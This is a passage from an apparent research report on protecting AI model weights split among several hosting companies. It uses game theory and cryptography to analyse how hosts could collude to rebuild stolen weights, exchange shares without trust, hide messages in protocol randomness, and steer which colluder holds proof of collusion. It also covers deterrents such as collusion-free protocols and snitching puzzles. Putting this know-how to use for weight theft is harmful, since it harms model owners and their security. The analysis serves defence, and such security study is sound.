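Repeated dealings can also help hosts collude, because each can punish a partner that betrays it. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) analyses this for researchers who secretly agree to review each other's papers and inflate the scores. Each keeps the agreement until the other visibly breaks it, and behaves honestly from then on. This threat sustains the agreement if future favours are worth more to each researcher than the effort and risk saved by breaking it now.

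Two hosts could do the same with successive models. Suppose one host receives its partner's share and doesn't send its own. It then has the only copy and gains $20 billion instead of $10 billion, but its partner won't cooperate on later releases. Leaving hosting fees aside, a host that keeps its side of the deal expects to net $2.5 billion per release, which is $10 billion minus an expected sanction of $7.5 billion, and the scheme ends if the owner discovers it. With one release a year and δ = 0.9, future collusion is worth about $8.1 billion today. That is less than the extra $10 billion, so each host has a reason to cheat the other.

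At a 10% chance of detection, however, the same future is worth $21 billion, and the hosts can trust each other. Better detection therefore makes collusion less profitable and the partners less reliable. A known end date also weakens their trust, because a host has no reason to deal fairly over a release it knows is the last. But large cloud companies buy from each other, share network links and will still deal with each other in other markets after an owner has left, so they may have other ways to punish a betrayal.

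## Rational secret sharing: whether distrustful hosts can exchange shares

Two hosts that want to pool their shares face the fair-exchange problem when future deals aren't valuable enough to keep them honest with each other. Each wants the other's share, but neither wants to send its own first. Cryptographers have studied whether a protocol can make such an exchange safe even for parties that will never deal with each other again.

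### Why neither host would send its share

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, treated the rebuilding of a shared secret as a game. They assumed that each party wants above all to learn the secret, and would also like as few others as possible to learn it. All parties send their messages at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see what the others do. For two hosts and a $20 billion prize, leaving sanctions aside, the possible results are:

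| | B sends its share | B withholds its share |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends its share** | $10 billion each | A gets nothing, B gets $20 billion |
| **A withholds its share** | A gets $20 billion, B gets nothing | Neither gets anything |

If B sends its share, A does better by withholding. If B withholds, A gets nothing either way. Withholding *weakly dominates* sending, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. B can reason the same way, so neither sends anything.

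With three hosts in a 2-of-3 arrangement, all of them sending their shares is a Nash equilibrium, because one host's silence can't keep the other two from learning the secret. But silence still weakly dominates sending. A host never does worse by staying silent, and it does better if exactly one other host sends its share, because it then learns the secret and keeps that host from learning it.

Spreading the exchange over several rounds doesn't help if everybody knows which round is the last. In that round, a host has no reason to send anything useful, because its partner can no longer respond by stopping. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Honest hosting can break down in the same way under a contract with a known end date. Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a known maximum length works, even if the parties release their secrets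 piece by piece. All the fair-exchange protocols they could find had such a maximum.

The proof assumes that parties rule out every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that becomes weakly dominated as a result, and so on. Halpern and Teague note that the result fails under some other standard definitions of equilibrium. The result may also be a weak barrier to exchanging shares of model weights, since each host would have almost the whole model near the end of a gradual swap. A host would then gain very little by withholding the last piece, and a small amount of trust might be enough to prevent it.

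### Hiding which round is the last

Halpern and Teague's solution is to make the end of the exchange unpredictable. In a simple version, three hosts hold shares of a 3-of-3 secret and each privately tosses a fair coin. A host that gets heads is supposed to send its share. All three then reveal their coins. If nobody cheated but the hosts still don't know the secret, the dealer issues new shares and the hosts try again. If a host got heads and sent nothing, the exchange ends for good.

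A host that cheats in this way learns the secret alone only if the other two also got heads, which happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise, the other two notice and stop, and the cheating host never learns the secret.

This version fails if exactly two hosts get heads, because the third receives both of their shares without sending its own and has no reason to continue. In the full protocol, the hosts first exchange disguised versions of their coin results, which reveal only whether the number of heads is odd or even. A host sends its share if the number is odd and its own coin shows heads. When the number is odd, either all three hosts send their shares or only one does, so no host can learn the secret alone if they all follow the rules.

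A host with heads that knows the total is odd can't tell whether the other two have two heads or two tails. If each coin lands heads with probability α, the chance that both have heads is

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

With a fair coin, this chance is 1/2, so withholding would be worth half of $20 billion, or $10 billion, which is more than the $6.67 billion each host would get from an honest exchange. If α is 0.4, the chance falls to 31% and withholding is worth only $6.2 billion, so each host does better by being honest. However, the exchange then takes longer, about 16 attempts or 78 rounds of messages on average, because it succeeds only when all three coins land heads.

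### Exchanges between two hosts

Halpern and Teague claimed that two parties could not exchange shares in this way. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, showed that they can if the dealer may issue shares of fake secrets. In each round, the dealer issues shares of the real secret with probability β. Otherwise it issues shares of a value that both parties recognise as fake once they combine the shares. Neither party can tell from its own share whether the round is real. If the value is fake, they continue to the next round. If one party withholds its share, the other never sends anything again.

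Let U be a host's payoff if both learn the secret, U⁺ its payoff if it alone does, and U⁻ its payoff if neither does. Following the protocol pays if

U > βU⁺ + (1 − β)U⁻

With the example's expected sanction of $7.5 billion, U is $2.5 billion and U⁺ is $12.5 billion. If a failed exchange carries no risk of detection, U⁻ is zero and β must be below 0.2, so the hosts need slightly more than five rounds on average. If a failed exchange is as risky as a successful one, the sanction lowers all three payoffs equally and doesn't affect the choice, so the hosts need slightly more than two rounds on average. In either case, their distrust makes the exchange longer but doesn't prevent it.

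Gordon and Katz also found a way to do without the dealer after it issues the first shares. The parties run a secure multi-party computation on those shares to produce new shares of a real or fake secret in each round. The dealer must sign the original shares so that nobody can enter a false one.

### Coalitions and encryption

A protocol that deters one cheat may not deter several who work together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call an equilibrium *k-resilient* if no group of up to k parties can improve any member's payoff by deviating together. If rebuilding the secret takes all n shares, their protocol is resilient to groups of up to n − 1, so two hosts in a 3-of-3 arrangement could not profit by cheating the third. The protocol doesn't require parties to care whether others learn the secret, and an extension allows for a few parties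 with unexpected aims.

Kol and Naor, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, object that earlier protocols based on encryption have a hidden last round. A party could try one new decryption key in each round, and after an enormous number of rounds it would have tried them all. It would then no longer need its partner to cooperate, so by backward induction cooperation would fail in that round and every earlier one.

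Kol and Naor's solution in *Games For Exchanging Information* avoids encryption. The dealer gives two parties lists of possible secrets, one longer than the other, and the real secret is the first entry that appears only on the longer list. Neither party knows whose list is longer, so neither can reliably tell when the real secret is coming. The lists can have any length. Kol and Naor prove that no two-party protocol with a maximum share size is an exact Nash equilibrium.

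The solution in *Cryptography and Game Theory* works with any shares that the parties can authenticate. In each round, the parties jointly generate a key and use it to encrypt their shares. Most of these keys destroy the information they encrypt, so nobody can ever decrypt the result. The parties learn whether a key works only after they have all sent their encrypted shares. Earlier rounds therefore contain nothing that a party could decode later, however long the exchange lasts.

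The hidden last round would hardly matter to hosts, because a model would be obsolete long before anyone could try every key. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to ignore it. The paper defines a kind of equilibrium that disregards gains that have only a negligible probability, and proves that a Nash equilibrium with unbreakable encryption remains an equilibrium of this kind when real encryption is used instead.

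### What the theory means for a weight owner

Researchers who study rational secret sharing want the parties to recover the secret, whereas a weight owner wants its hosts to fail. Every working protocol is therefore bad for the owner, since it shows that hosts can pool their shares without trusting each other. The impossibility results are more encouraging, but they protect the weights only if their assumptions hold for hosts.

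An owner would not issue fake shares to help its hosts collude. But the hosts could replace the owner as dealer with a secure computation, as Gordon and Katz propose, and they already run such computations together to serve the model. The computation would be slow on hundreds of gigabytes of shares, but the hosts would need to steal the model only once.

The hosts would still need a way to check each other's shares, and extra hosts can make this easier. If four hosts exchange shares of a 2-of-4 secret and at most one cheats, the protocol of Abraham and colleagues works without signatures. Two hosts on their own have no spare shares to compare, so if the owner hasn't signed the shares, one host could send a false share and its partner would find out only when the rebuilt model produced nonsense.

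Simultaneous messages are harder to replace. Gordon and Katz point out that if parties can see the others' messages before sending their own, they will all wait. Exchanging sealed messages beforehand doesn't help, because someone still has to unseal theirs first.

Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache avoid the problem in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* by revealing which round was real only in the next round. By the time a party knows it has the secret, its partner has it too. Their protocol works on ordinary networks, even if messages arrive late or out of order. It needs specially prepared shares, and it fails if the parties have another way to recognise the secret.

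A host can easily recognise the correct model weights by running them. If it received its partner's message first, it could rebuild a candidate set of weights, check whether the model produced sensible text, and if so stop before sending its own message. Fuchsbauer and colleagues say that this weakness is inherent in exchanges without simultaneous messages. It is probably the most useful obstacle in this literature for an owner, although it matters less if the hosts have other reasons to deal fairly with each other.

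Not knowing each other's payoffs is a much weaker obstacle for the hosts. Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, prove that no single two-party protocol works for every value the parties might place on learning the secret alone, even with simultaneous messages. Such a protocol would have to be fair even against a party whose only aim was to break it. Without simultaneous messages, two parties could use it to toss a fair coin over a network, which Cleve proved impossible.

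But hosts need to know only an upper limit on what a sole copy is worth. Let r be the value of a shared copy divided by the value of a sole copy, and suppose a host without a copy gets nothing. Asharov and Lindell show that the average number of rounds must exceed 1/(8√r). This minimum reaches 1,000 rounds only if a sole copy is worth 64 million times as much as a shared one. Gordon and Katz's protocol needs more rounds than the minimum, but slightly more than 100 would be enough if a sole copy were worth 100 times as much as a shared one. With more than two parties, one protocol can work for all realistic payoffs, according to the journal version, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* (2011).

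Distrust is an obstacle mainly between rivals, since other hosts may not mind if their partners get a copy. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) notes that researchers use the preference for exclusivity mainly to prove what protocols can't do, and leave it out when they design ones that work. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) argues that the secret is usually a common good, or gives access to one, and that revealing shares can then be a natural Nash equilibrium. For example, two hosts in different markets could each make full use of the same weights. If a copy is worth $10 billion to a host whether or not its partner also has one, the host gains nothing by withholding its share.

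All these protocols deter cheating by threatening to leave the cheater without the secret. Kol and Naor explain in *Games For Exchanging Information* that this threat lets rational parties achieve a fairness that is impossible against malicious ones. The threat doesn't work against a host that has no use for the model, such as one that joined only to collect evidence for the owner.

Hosts that query the model jointly, without pooling their shares, mostly avoid the fair-exchange problem. One host could withhold an answer from the others, but it would gain little and might lose access to every later answer.

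### Contracts and intermediaries

A binding contract would make most of these protocols unnecessary. If a host that withheld its share had to pay its partner more than $10 billion, it would be better off sending the share, even if the partner had already sent its own. No court would enforce a contract to steal a customer's model, so the hosts would need another way to enforce their agreement.

The hosts could also use a mediator they both trust. Abraham and colleagues note that a trusted mediator can simply send the secret to each party. The mediator could wait until it had both shares, so neither host would have to go first. But it could keep a copy of the weights, and it would be one more party that might expose the theft.

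Suppose the intermediary works for free and is as likely as either host to give the group away. Each host's expected loss then rises to $10.8 billion, the same as with a third host, and exceeds its $10 billion gain. The intermediary would solve the hosts' trust problem but make the theft unprofitable unless the prize were above $21.6 billion.

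## Which hosts would join, and how they would divide the gain

Hosts that can exchange shares safely still have to agree on who takes part and how much each gets. Cooperative game theory studies such agreements. It starts from what each group of players, or coalition, could gain by working together, and assumes that members keep their agreements. Colluding hosts can't rely on that assumption, but the theory shows which agreements they would want to make.

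### What each group could gain

The value of a coalition is the most its members can get in total without anyone else's help. In the example, a colluding group gets the $20 billion prize minus an expected sanction of $7.5 billion for each member. With 2-of-3 sharing, one host alone gets nothing, and any two hosts net $20 billion − $15 billion = $5 billion. If all three pooled their shares, they would lose $2.5 billion in total.

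Three hosts could still collect $5 billion as a group if two of them pooled their shares and paid the third. Lin and colleagues mention this possibility for leaked keys. If an investigation exposes only the members whose shares were used in the leak, a large group can use as few members' shares as possible and divide the money among all its members.

The *core*, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, recommends as a prediction when players are free to form any group, is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Suppose A, B and C are to receive net gains of a, b and c, in billions of dollars. With 2-of-3, no pair wants to leave if

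a + b ≥ 5, a + c ≥ 5 and b + c ≥ 5

Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 15, so the hosts would need at least $7.5 billion to satisfy every pair. They have only $5 billion, so the core is empty.

With 3-of-3, no smaller group can gain anything by leaving, so a division of the gain is in the core as long as no host ends up with less than zero. Before sanctions, every such division of the $20 billion qualifies. After sanctions, the theft loses money, and the core contains only the outcome in which all three hosts stay honest and gain nothing. If the prize were $31 billion, the high estimate, the three hosts would net $8.5 billion after sanctions, and every such division of it would be in the core.

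The two arrangements differ because each host has a veto under 3-of-3. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *The Core* that, in games where a coalition gets either everything or nothing, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto. If some players have one, they divide everything among themselves and the others get nothing.

The *Shapley value* instead pays each host the average amount it adds to the group's value when the hosts join one at a time in a random order. With 2-of-3, the second host to join adds $5 billion and the others add nothing. Each host is equally likely to be second, so each receives about $1.67 billion.

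The two methods differ more when the hosts have different roles. Suppose the owner splits the weights so that a theft requires A's share and either B's or C's. A adds $5 billion whenever it arrives second or third, so its Shapley value is $3.33 billion, and B and C get $0.83 billion each. The core gives A the whole $5 billion, because A can turn to C if B asks for more than its expected sanction. Serrano treats the Shapley value mainly as a fair division and the core as a prediction, and companies stealing together would probably care less about fairness.

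### When the excluded host makes a better offer

An empty core means some host can always make a better offer. Suppose A and B agree to net $2.5 billion each. C would get nothing, so it offers A $3.5 billion and keeps $1.5 billion. B can then offer C $2.5 billion, and A can offer C even more. Any agreement can be broken this way, which might seem to protect the owner.

But parliaments in which no party has a veto have the same problem and still pass budgets. Hosts would settle even more easily, because the transfer takes minutes and can't be undone, so C's offer comes too late once A and B have each other's shares. A and B also have no reason to tell C about their plan, and C can't outbid a deal it doesn't know about. The instability would therefore mostly affect who takes part and on what terms. It helps the owner to the extent that each new offer gives another company evidence of the plan.

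The instability can disappear when hosts have different amounts to lose. Suppose again that A, B and C have $117 billion, $50 billion and $10 billion to lose. B and C would net $11 billion together, A and C would net only $0.95 billion, and A and B would lose money. A can't offer C more than $0.95 billion, so B and C have a stable deal as long as C gets at least that much. In general, the core is empty in a 2-of-3 arrangement only if the gains of the two less profitable pairs add up to more than the gain of the most profitable pair. An owner that wants its hosts to undermine each other's deals should therefore choose hosts with similar amounts to lose.

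### How the hosts would bargain

Even in a stable group, the members have to agree on one division, and patience is an advantage in bargaining over it. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and each values money less the later it arrives. If A values a dollar received one round later at 99 cents and B values it at 95 cents, A gets 84% of the gain when it makes the first offer, or $4.2 billion of the pair's $5 billion. A host that urgently needs cash would be easy to recruit and would get a small share.

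With 3-of-3, any host can hold up the deal to demand more. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority and unanimity rule in an experiment. Under unanimity, participants were more likely to reject offers, and groups lost more to delay. If the prize shrank as fast as AI prices fall on average, 47% a quarter, while the hosts bargained, it would drop from $20 billion to the $15 billion at which two hosts break even in about six weeks.

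A host's bargaining power also depends on its fallback if the talks fail, such as already having a good imitation of the model. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) shows that a better fallback always raises a player's expected payoff under unanimity, but can lower it when fewer votes are enough. According to the University of Nottingham's summary of the paper's experiment, participants with a good fallback demanded and received more under unanimity, but the others were more likely to leave them out under majority rule. A host with a lot to lose is in a similar position because it also needs a better offer before it will agree.

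An outside buyer could play the hosts off against each other. Suppose a foreign government values the weights at $20 billion, doesn't fear sanctions, and needs shares from any two of three hosts that can't use the model themselves. Only the buyer then has a veto, so in the core it gets the whole $5 billion gain. It can pay two hosts slightly more than $7.5 billion each and replace any host that asks for more. The hosts don't need to trust each other or even communicate. If all three shares were required, the buyer would have to pay at least $22.5 billion, and each host could hold out for more.

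### Promises that nobody can enforce

C's offer of $3.5 billion is only a promise, and A cannot enforce it. Two kinds of equilibrium apply to groups whose members can talk to each other, and they differ in how much weight they give to such promises.

In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group can benefit all its members by changing their choices. Honest hosting is not a strong Nash equilibrium in the 2-of-3 example, because two hosts can gain $2.5 billion each by pooling their shares. It is one with 3-of-3, because the theft loses money.

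Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations by a coalition, meaning those from which no smaller group within the coalition has a selfenforcing way to profit by deviating again. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use the prisoner's dilemma to show how this differs from a strong equilibrium. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, so mutual betrayal isn't a strong equilibrium, but it is coalition-proof because each would break an agreement to cooperate.

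The second definition fits hosts better, and whether honest hosting is coalition-proof under it depends on how they exchange shares. If A can receive B's share without sending its own, A expects $12.5 billion from cheating and $2.5 billion from dealing fairly, so the plan to collude isn't self-enforcing and honest hosting is coalition-proof. If the hosts can exchange shares fairly, neither can gain by cheating, and honest hosting isn't coalition-proof.

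A pair of colluders can also be more stable when promises can't be enforced. If nobody believes promises of money, C can offer A only the chance to pool shares, which is worth the same $10 billion with C as with B. A has no reason to switch, so the bidding that empties the core never starts. C could pay A in advance, but A might take the money and stay with B.

An owner should nevertheless aim for a stricter standard than coalition-proofness, because it can't know what private ways the hosts have to enforce a deal. The resilience that Abraham and colleagues require of their protocols also rules out plans that benefit only one member of a group, since that member could threaten the others or pay them to go along.

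### When every colluder has a copy

Every colluding host can keep a complete copy of the model weights, whereas a stolen dollar would go to only one host. These copies compete with each other, which can shrink the total gain, even though copying seems to make the gain easier to divide.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives a simple example of such competition. Two companies offer equally good models. The first charges 6 cents per token, which costs it 1 cent to provide, and the second charges 7 cents per token, which costs it 4 cents. If they compete on price, the first can win the customer by charging about 4 cents, because the second would lose money below that.

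Suppose one host can sell $1 worth of answers from a stolen model at a computing cost of 18 cents, for a profit of 82 cents. A second host has the same model, but its costs are 30 cents. The first host has to cut its price to just under 30 cents to keep its customers, which leaves it a profit of 12 cents, and the second host sells nothing. Competition has eliminated 85% of the profit. If both hosts had costs of 18 cents, competition would eliminate all of the profit. The owner sells the model too, so even a single thief has some competition, but the owner has much more to lose from a price war than a second thief does.

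Open-weight models show what happens when many companies can run the same weights. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 20 providers serve some of these models, and that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. The price gap is between different models, so competition among hosts may not explain all of it. Open models also handled less than 30% of the traffic despite their low prices, which suggests that customers care about more than price and test scores. Two hosts with different customers might therefore keep part of their profit even if they compete.

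Selling copies creates a similar problem. In *Reselling Information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2022) consider a seller with information worth $1 to each of two buyers. If the buyers can't resell it, the seller gets 50 cents from each. If they can, the first to buy it becomes a second seller, and the price for the remaining buyer falls towards zero, even though that buyer deals with only one seller at a time. This is because a seller who refuses a low offer may lose the sale to the other seller, while the buyer loses only a little time by waiting.

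With two sellers, the formula for the price simplifies to r/(2r + λ), where λ is how often each pair meets in a year and r is the yearly rate at which waiting reduces the value of a deal. With five meetings a year and an r of 0.1, the price is about 2 cents. A model that loses value 13-fold a year has an r of about 2.7, and the price rises to 26 cents because the buyer loses more by waiting. Two hosts selling copies of a new model would therefore lose much, but not all, of its value to competition.

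Ali and colleagues also describe a way around the problem. The seller collects payment from all but one of the buyers before releasing the information to anyone. Hosts could do this before pooling their shares, while neither can sell without the other, but their customers would have to pay thieves in advance for something that doesn't exist yet.

After pooling, the hosts would have to agree not to resell. Nakayama (1991), in *Bargaining for an Information Good with Externalities*, works out when holders of a copy would want to keep such an agreement. Let E(m) be what each holder earns when there are m of them. Nobody gains by selling to k newcomers if

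E(m) ≥ (1 + k) × E(m + k)

for every possible k. Suppose two hosts earn $10 billion each, and a third copy would reduce that to $7 billion. One host and a buyer would then earn $14 billion between them, compared with the $10 billion that the host earns now. Both can profit from the sale, at the other host's expense. If a third copy reduced earnings to $4 billion each, the sale wouldn't pay. Nakayama finds that two holders can also restrain each other by threatening to resell in return, but accepts that secret sales undermine such agreements.

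To protect their gain, colluders would therefore have to fix prices or divide up customers, promise not to sell further copies, and find a way to check on each other. They would be running an ordinary cartel on top of the theft, with the continuing risk of discovery that brings. Joint queries would avoid this problem but are too slow to serve many customers.

In the 2-of-3 example, the pair's net gain is $5 billion, so competition could make the theft unprofitable if it removed a quarter of the $20 billion prize. The loss would depend on how the hosts used their copies. Serving customers accounts for about an eighth of the high estimate of W and a third of the middle one, which would put roughly $2.6 billion or $7 billion of the prize at risk. Hosts that used their copies for internal research would compete less directly, so two rival developers that only wanted to improve their own models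 could keep most of the prize.

### When the other host refuses and reports

Before any bargaining, one host has to approach another, which might refuse and go to the owner. Let s be the chance that B responds to A's proposal in this way, with enough proof for A to suffer the full sanction. Otherwise B joins and A nets $2.5 billion. Making the proposal pays only if

(1 − s) × $2.5 billion > s × $50 billion

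The two sides are equal when s is about 4.8%, so even a 5% chance that B reports would deter A. With a prize of $31 billion, the limit rises to about 14% for 2-of-3. For 3-of-3 it is only 2.7% per host, because A has to approach two hosts and either could report.

These limits may be too low, since a court would probably punish a proposal less than a completed theft. If the sanction for a failed proposal were $5 billion, A could accept a 33% risk in the original example. A could also start with vague hints that B couldn't use as proof.

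B might report even if the owner offered no reward, because exposing A could win it more of the owner's business. Suppose each host earns an extra $0.5 billion a year from the owner. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth $5 billion today, too little to deter collusion on its own. B would net $10 billion − 0.15 × $55 billion = $1.75 billion by joining. It would do better to report if the owner then gave it new business worth more than $1.75 billion, which is just over a third of the value of A's contract. The owner couldn't give A's share to B, because B could then rebuild the weights alone from two shares, but it could buy other computing services from B.

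Reporting could also hurt B, which might face an investigation of its own or lose business from A. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, C, the excluded host, has less reason to stay silent. If C learns of the plan while bidding to join and then loses to B, it has no gain to protect and hasn't given anyone its share of the weights. A and B would have to pay C to keep quiet, or make sure that it never finds out.

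## Protocols that limit secret communication or make collusion provable

A host has to communicate with a partner to collude, and a partner that wants to report the plan needs evidence. Cryptographers have designed some protocols that keep the parties from passing each other secret messages, and others that produce proof of collusion that a judge can check.

### How random numbers can hide a message

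Secure protocols need random numbers, and a party that chooses those numbers can use them to send a message. Suppose host A must send everyone a random number from 0 to 99 and wants to tell B that its share is 17. They have already agreed on a secret code number, 31. A adds it to 17 and sends 48. B subtracts 31 and gets 17, but everyone else sees a number that is as likely as any other. If A and B use a new code number each time, nobody watching the messages can tell that anything is wrong.

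Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent one. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, give the example of a photographer in a censored country who sends out a portrait of a middle-aged man. The picture means 0 if the thirtieth hair from the left is white, and 1 otherwise. They explain that cryptography makes the problem worse because nobody can detect steganography in messages that contain enough randomness, and every secure protocol has to contain a lot of randomness.

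Most security proofs ignore hidden messages because they assume that dishonest parties can already talk to each other. They show limits on what a group of colluders can learn or change, but not that the protocol prevents collusion. This isn't enough for auctions or for poker, where two players who secretly share their cards have an unfair advantage even if the deal is fair. In one US radio spectrum auction, bidders signalled to each other through the auction itself and divided up the licences at low prices.

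### Protocols that add no new way to collude

Lepinski and colleagues define a *collusion-free protocol* by comparing it with an ideal version of the same task. In the ideal version, each player sits in a sealed room and can communicate only with a trusted dealer during the game, though players may agree on a strategy beforehand and talk afterwards. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players who can communicate only through it during the game can achieve no more than they could in the ideal version.

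The formal definition of collusion-freeness requires a separate simulator for each dishonest player, whereas an ordinary security proof uses a single simulator for one attacker who controls them all. Each simulator works in the ideal version, depends only on its own player's strategy, and can't communicate with the others. If their combined results look the same as the real ones, the players can't have used the protocol's messages to coordinate.

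The definition allows communication that is part of the game itself. In draw poker, a player announces which of its five cards it wants to replace. The player can use the 32 possible choices to send a partner a message, but could do the same in the sealed rooms.

Lepinski and colleagues built a protocol that uses all its randomness before the game starts, when the players exchange random numbers by public broadcast and in sealed paper envelopes. They can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has received any cards yet, so they have nothing useful to tell each other. Once the game begins, a player's earlier random numbers and chosen move determine the only valid message it can send. The player must prove that its message is valid, and the honest players stop the game if it sends anything else. The protocol works for any game with a finite number of stages in which every move is public. The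 envelopes are essential because some of these games have no collusion-free protocol if the players can only broadcast.

Paper envelopes are of little use to companies on a network. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) replaces them with a mediator that relays every message and adds its own randomness. If A sends 48 and the mediator adds 77, B receives 25 and can no longer recover the 17. The protocol must be designed so that its legitimate content survives the added randomness. A dishonest mediator could let hidden messages through, but the protocol would still keep its ordinary privacy and correctness.

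Alwen and colleagues first did this for two basic cryptographic tasks. The following year, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues extended the method to any joint computation. Each party computes its next message jointly with the mediator, and only the mediator sees it. The mediator then sends every other party a separately sealed version that contains no trace of the sender's random choices.

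A party can send a message even by quitting early. In a protocol with 1,000 rounds, it could send its partner about ten bits by choosing which round to quit in. The 2009 protocol hides who quit and when, so the others learn only that someone quit, which is a single bit.

The Maccabi Health Fund in Israel once ran an auction much like this without any cryptography. It put representatives of the bidding insurance companies in separate rooms, searched them for phones, and sent an auctioneer from room to room to collect the bids.

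### When the parties already have another channel

A collusion-free protocol can still help parties communicate secretly if they have even a small channel outside it. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a deliberately flawed mediator. The mediator accepts a 256-bit message from one player and gives that player a random 128-bit password. Anyone who later presents the password receives the message. Players with no outside contact gain nothing, because the second player would have to guess the password. But if the first player can send 128 bits outside the protocol, it can pass on the password, and the second player can then retrieve the 256-bit message.

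A *collusion-preserving* protocol preserves the parties' existing ability to collude without adding to it. If they can exchange c bits by other means, running the protocol doesn't let them exchange more than c bits beyond what the ideal version of the task allows.

That guarantee is precise, but it gives an owner almost no protection against companies that can phone each other. Lepinski and colleagues point out that even poker players can still wink, cough or time their messages carefully. For two cloud providers, c is already more than large enough for them to pool their shares. Two hosts in the 2-of-3 example would still net $5 billion between them, even if they could hide nothing in the inference protocol's messages.

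Applying these protocols to inference would also require much more computation and communication. In the system of Dong and colleagues, hosts send their masked results directly to each other, so two colluders wouldn't even need to disguise a share. A mediator would have to handle all the gigabytes of traffic behind each token and do extra cryptography on it. In *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020) sought to remove the need for a mediator, envelopes or physical presence, but no protocol can prevent hosts from communicating outside it.

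Hidden channels matter more when the parties are strangers. In a large system that picks its participants at random, dishonest participants may have no way to find each other except through the protocol. An owner could try to keep the hosts strangers by routing all traffic through a mediator and not telling any host who the others are. But so few companies can host a frontier model that each could probably guess who the others are.

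### Why a signed share is weak evidence

If an owner can't stop its hosts from talking, it can try to deter them from colluding by making them fear that a partner might later prove it. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme in which rebuilding a secret illegally gives at least one of the colluders a proof that it can send to a *judge*, a simple program that anybody can check. The judge could be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the parties' deposits and confiscates them under fixed rules. For companies with a reputation to protect, a public notice board would be enough, because anyone who read the proof there could verify it.

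The scheme must meet two requirements. *Punishability* means that if t or more hosts illegally learn anything about the secret, one of them ends up with a valid proof against another. If they succeed only some of the time, a proof exists at least about as often. *Unframability* means that nobody can make a valid proof against a host that followed the rules, even if the owner and all the other hosts conspire.

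Having the owner sign each share is not enough to prove collusion, even though B could then show the judge A's signed share as evidence of a leak. A could send B the share without the signature. The hosts could also enter their shares into a secure multi-party computation that outputs only the secret, so neither would have the other's share to show. And because the owner knows every signed share, it could give A's to B and then accuse A of leaking it.

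The use of MPC is a particularly serious problem with model hosts because the owner pays them to compute jointly on shares.

### Puzzles that are easy for one machine

Dziembowski and colleagues get around the problem with a task that one machine can do quickly but that is very slow inside MPC. The task is to compute many hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short string that looks random, and even a slight change to the input gives a completely different string. One graphics processor can compute billions of hashes a second. Hashes lack the simple algebraic structure that makes addition fast on shares, so hosts have to do far more work to compute one jointly.

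To set up a puzzle, each host picks a long random number and keeps it secret, and the owner picks a short random number, Y. The owner and hosts then use MPC to compute a single hash of X and Y, where X is the combination of all the hosts' numbers, without anyone learning X. They give the result, Z, to the judge. They repeat this with new numbers to make, say, 128 puzzles. The owner then encrypts the secret with a key made from one bit of each Y and gives the encrypted secret to all the hosts.

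To recover the secret, the hosts have to find the Ys. The easy way is for each to send its random numbers to one host, which combines them to get each X and then tries values of Y until the hash matches Z. If Y is 24 bits long, this takes about 8.4 million attempts per puzzle on average, which can be done in a fraction of a second. But that host then knows a matching X and Y. It couldn't have learned X unless the others had given it their numbers, so the pair proves collusion, and the judge can check it by computing a single hash.

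The hosts could try to avoid creating this proof by searching for the Ys inside MPC, where nobody sees X, but they would then have to compute all those hashes jointly. The scheme assumes a limit on how many joint hashes they can compute, and sets the difficulty so that solving all the puzzles takes at least eight times that number on average. It uses many puzzles because the hosts might guess a single Y early by luck, but the chance of guessing enough of many Ys is negligible.

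An honest host is safe from false accusations because nobody else knows its random numbers. Without them, even the owner and all the other hosts together can't work out X.

This version requires every host's cooperation to recover the secret. For a t-of-n arrangement, the owner sets up a two-host version between each pair of hosts and splits the secret twice, so that a host can't recover even its own share without help from others. With three hosts, the protocol uses nine pairings, so at 128 puzzles per pairing the set-up takes 1,152 joint hashes.

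Dziembowski and colleagues had short-lived secrets in mind, such as sealed bids, votes and blockchain transactions, which are supposed to become public after a while. Model weights have to stay secret for much longer, which gives colluders more time to compute hashes jointly, but this is manageable. If two hosts can compute 10,000 joint hashes a second, they could compute about 158 billion in six months. Puzzles designed for that limit would take about 2.2 trillion hashes to solve, which a single processor computing 10 billion a second could do in less than four minutes. Large cloud companies might compute joint hashes much faster, and the owner would then have to make the puzzles harder.

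### Who would hold the proof

Punishability guarantees only that one of the colluders has a proof, and the colluders can influence which one. Dziembowski and colleagues describe a group that chooses a leader to solve the puzzles and send everyone else the secret. Each member has an equal chance of ending up with the proof if the group draws the leader at random, but if it agrees on a leader in advance, only that leader can get it. Hosts would presumably pick the one they thought least likely to report, such as the company with the most to lose from a scandal.

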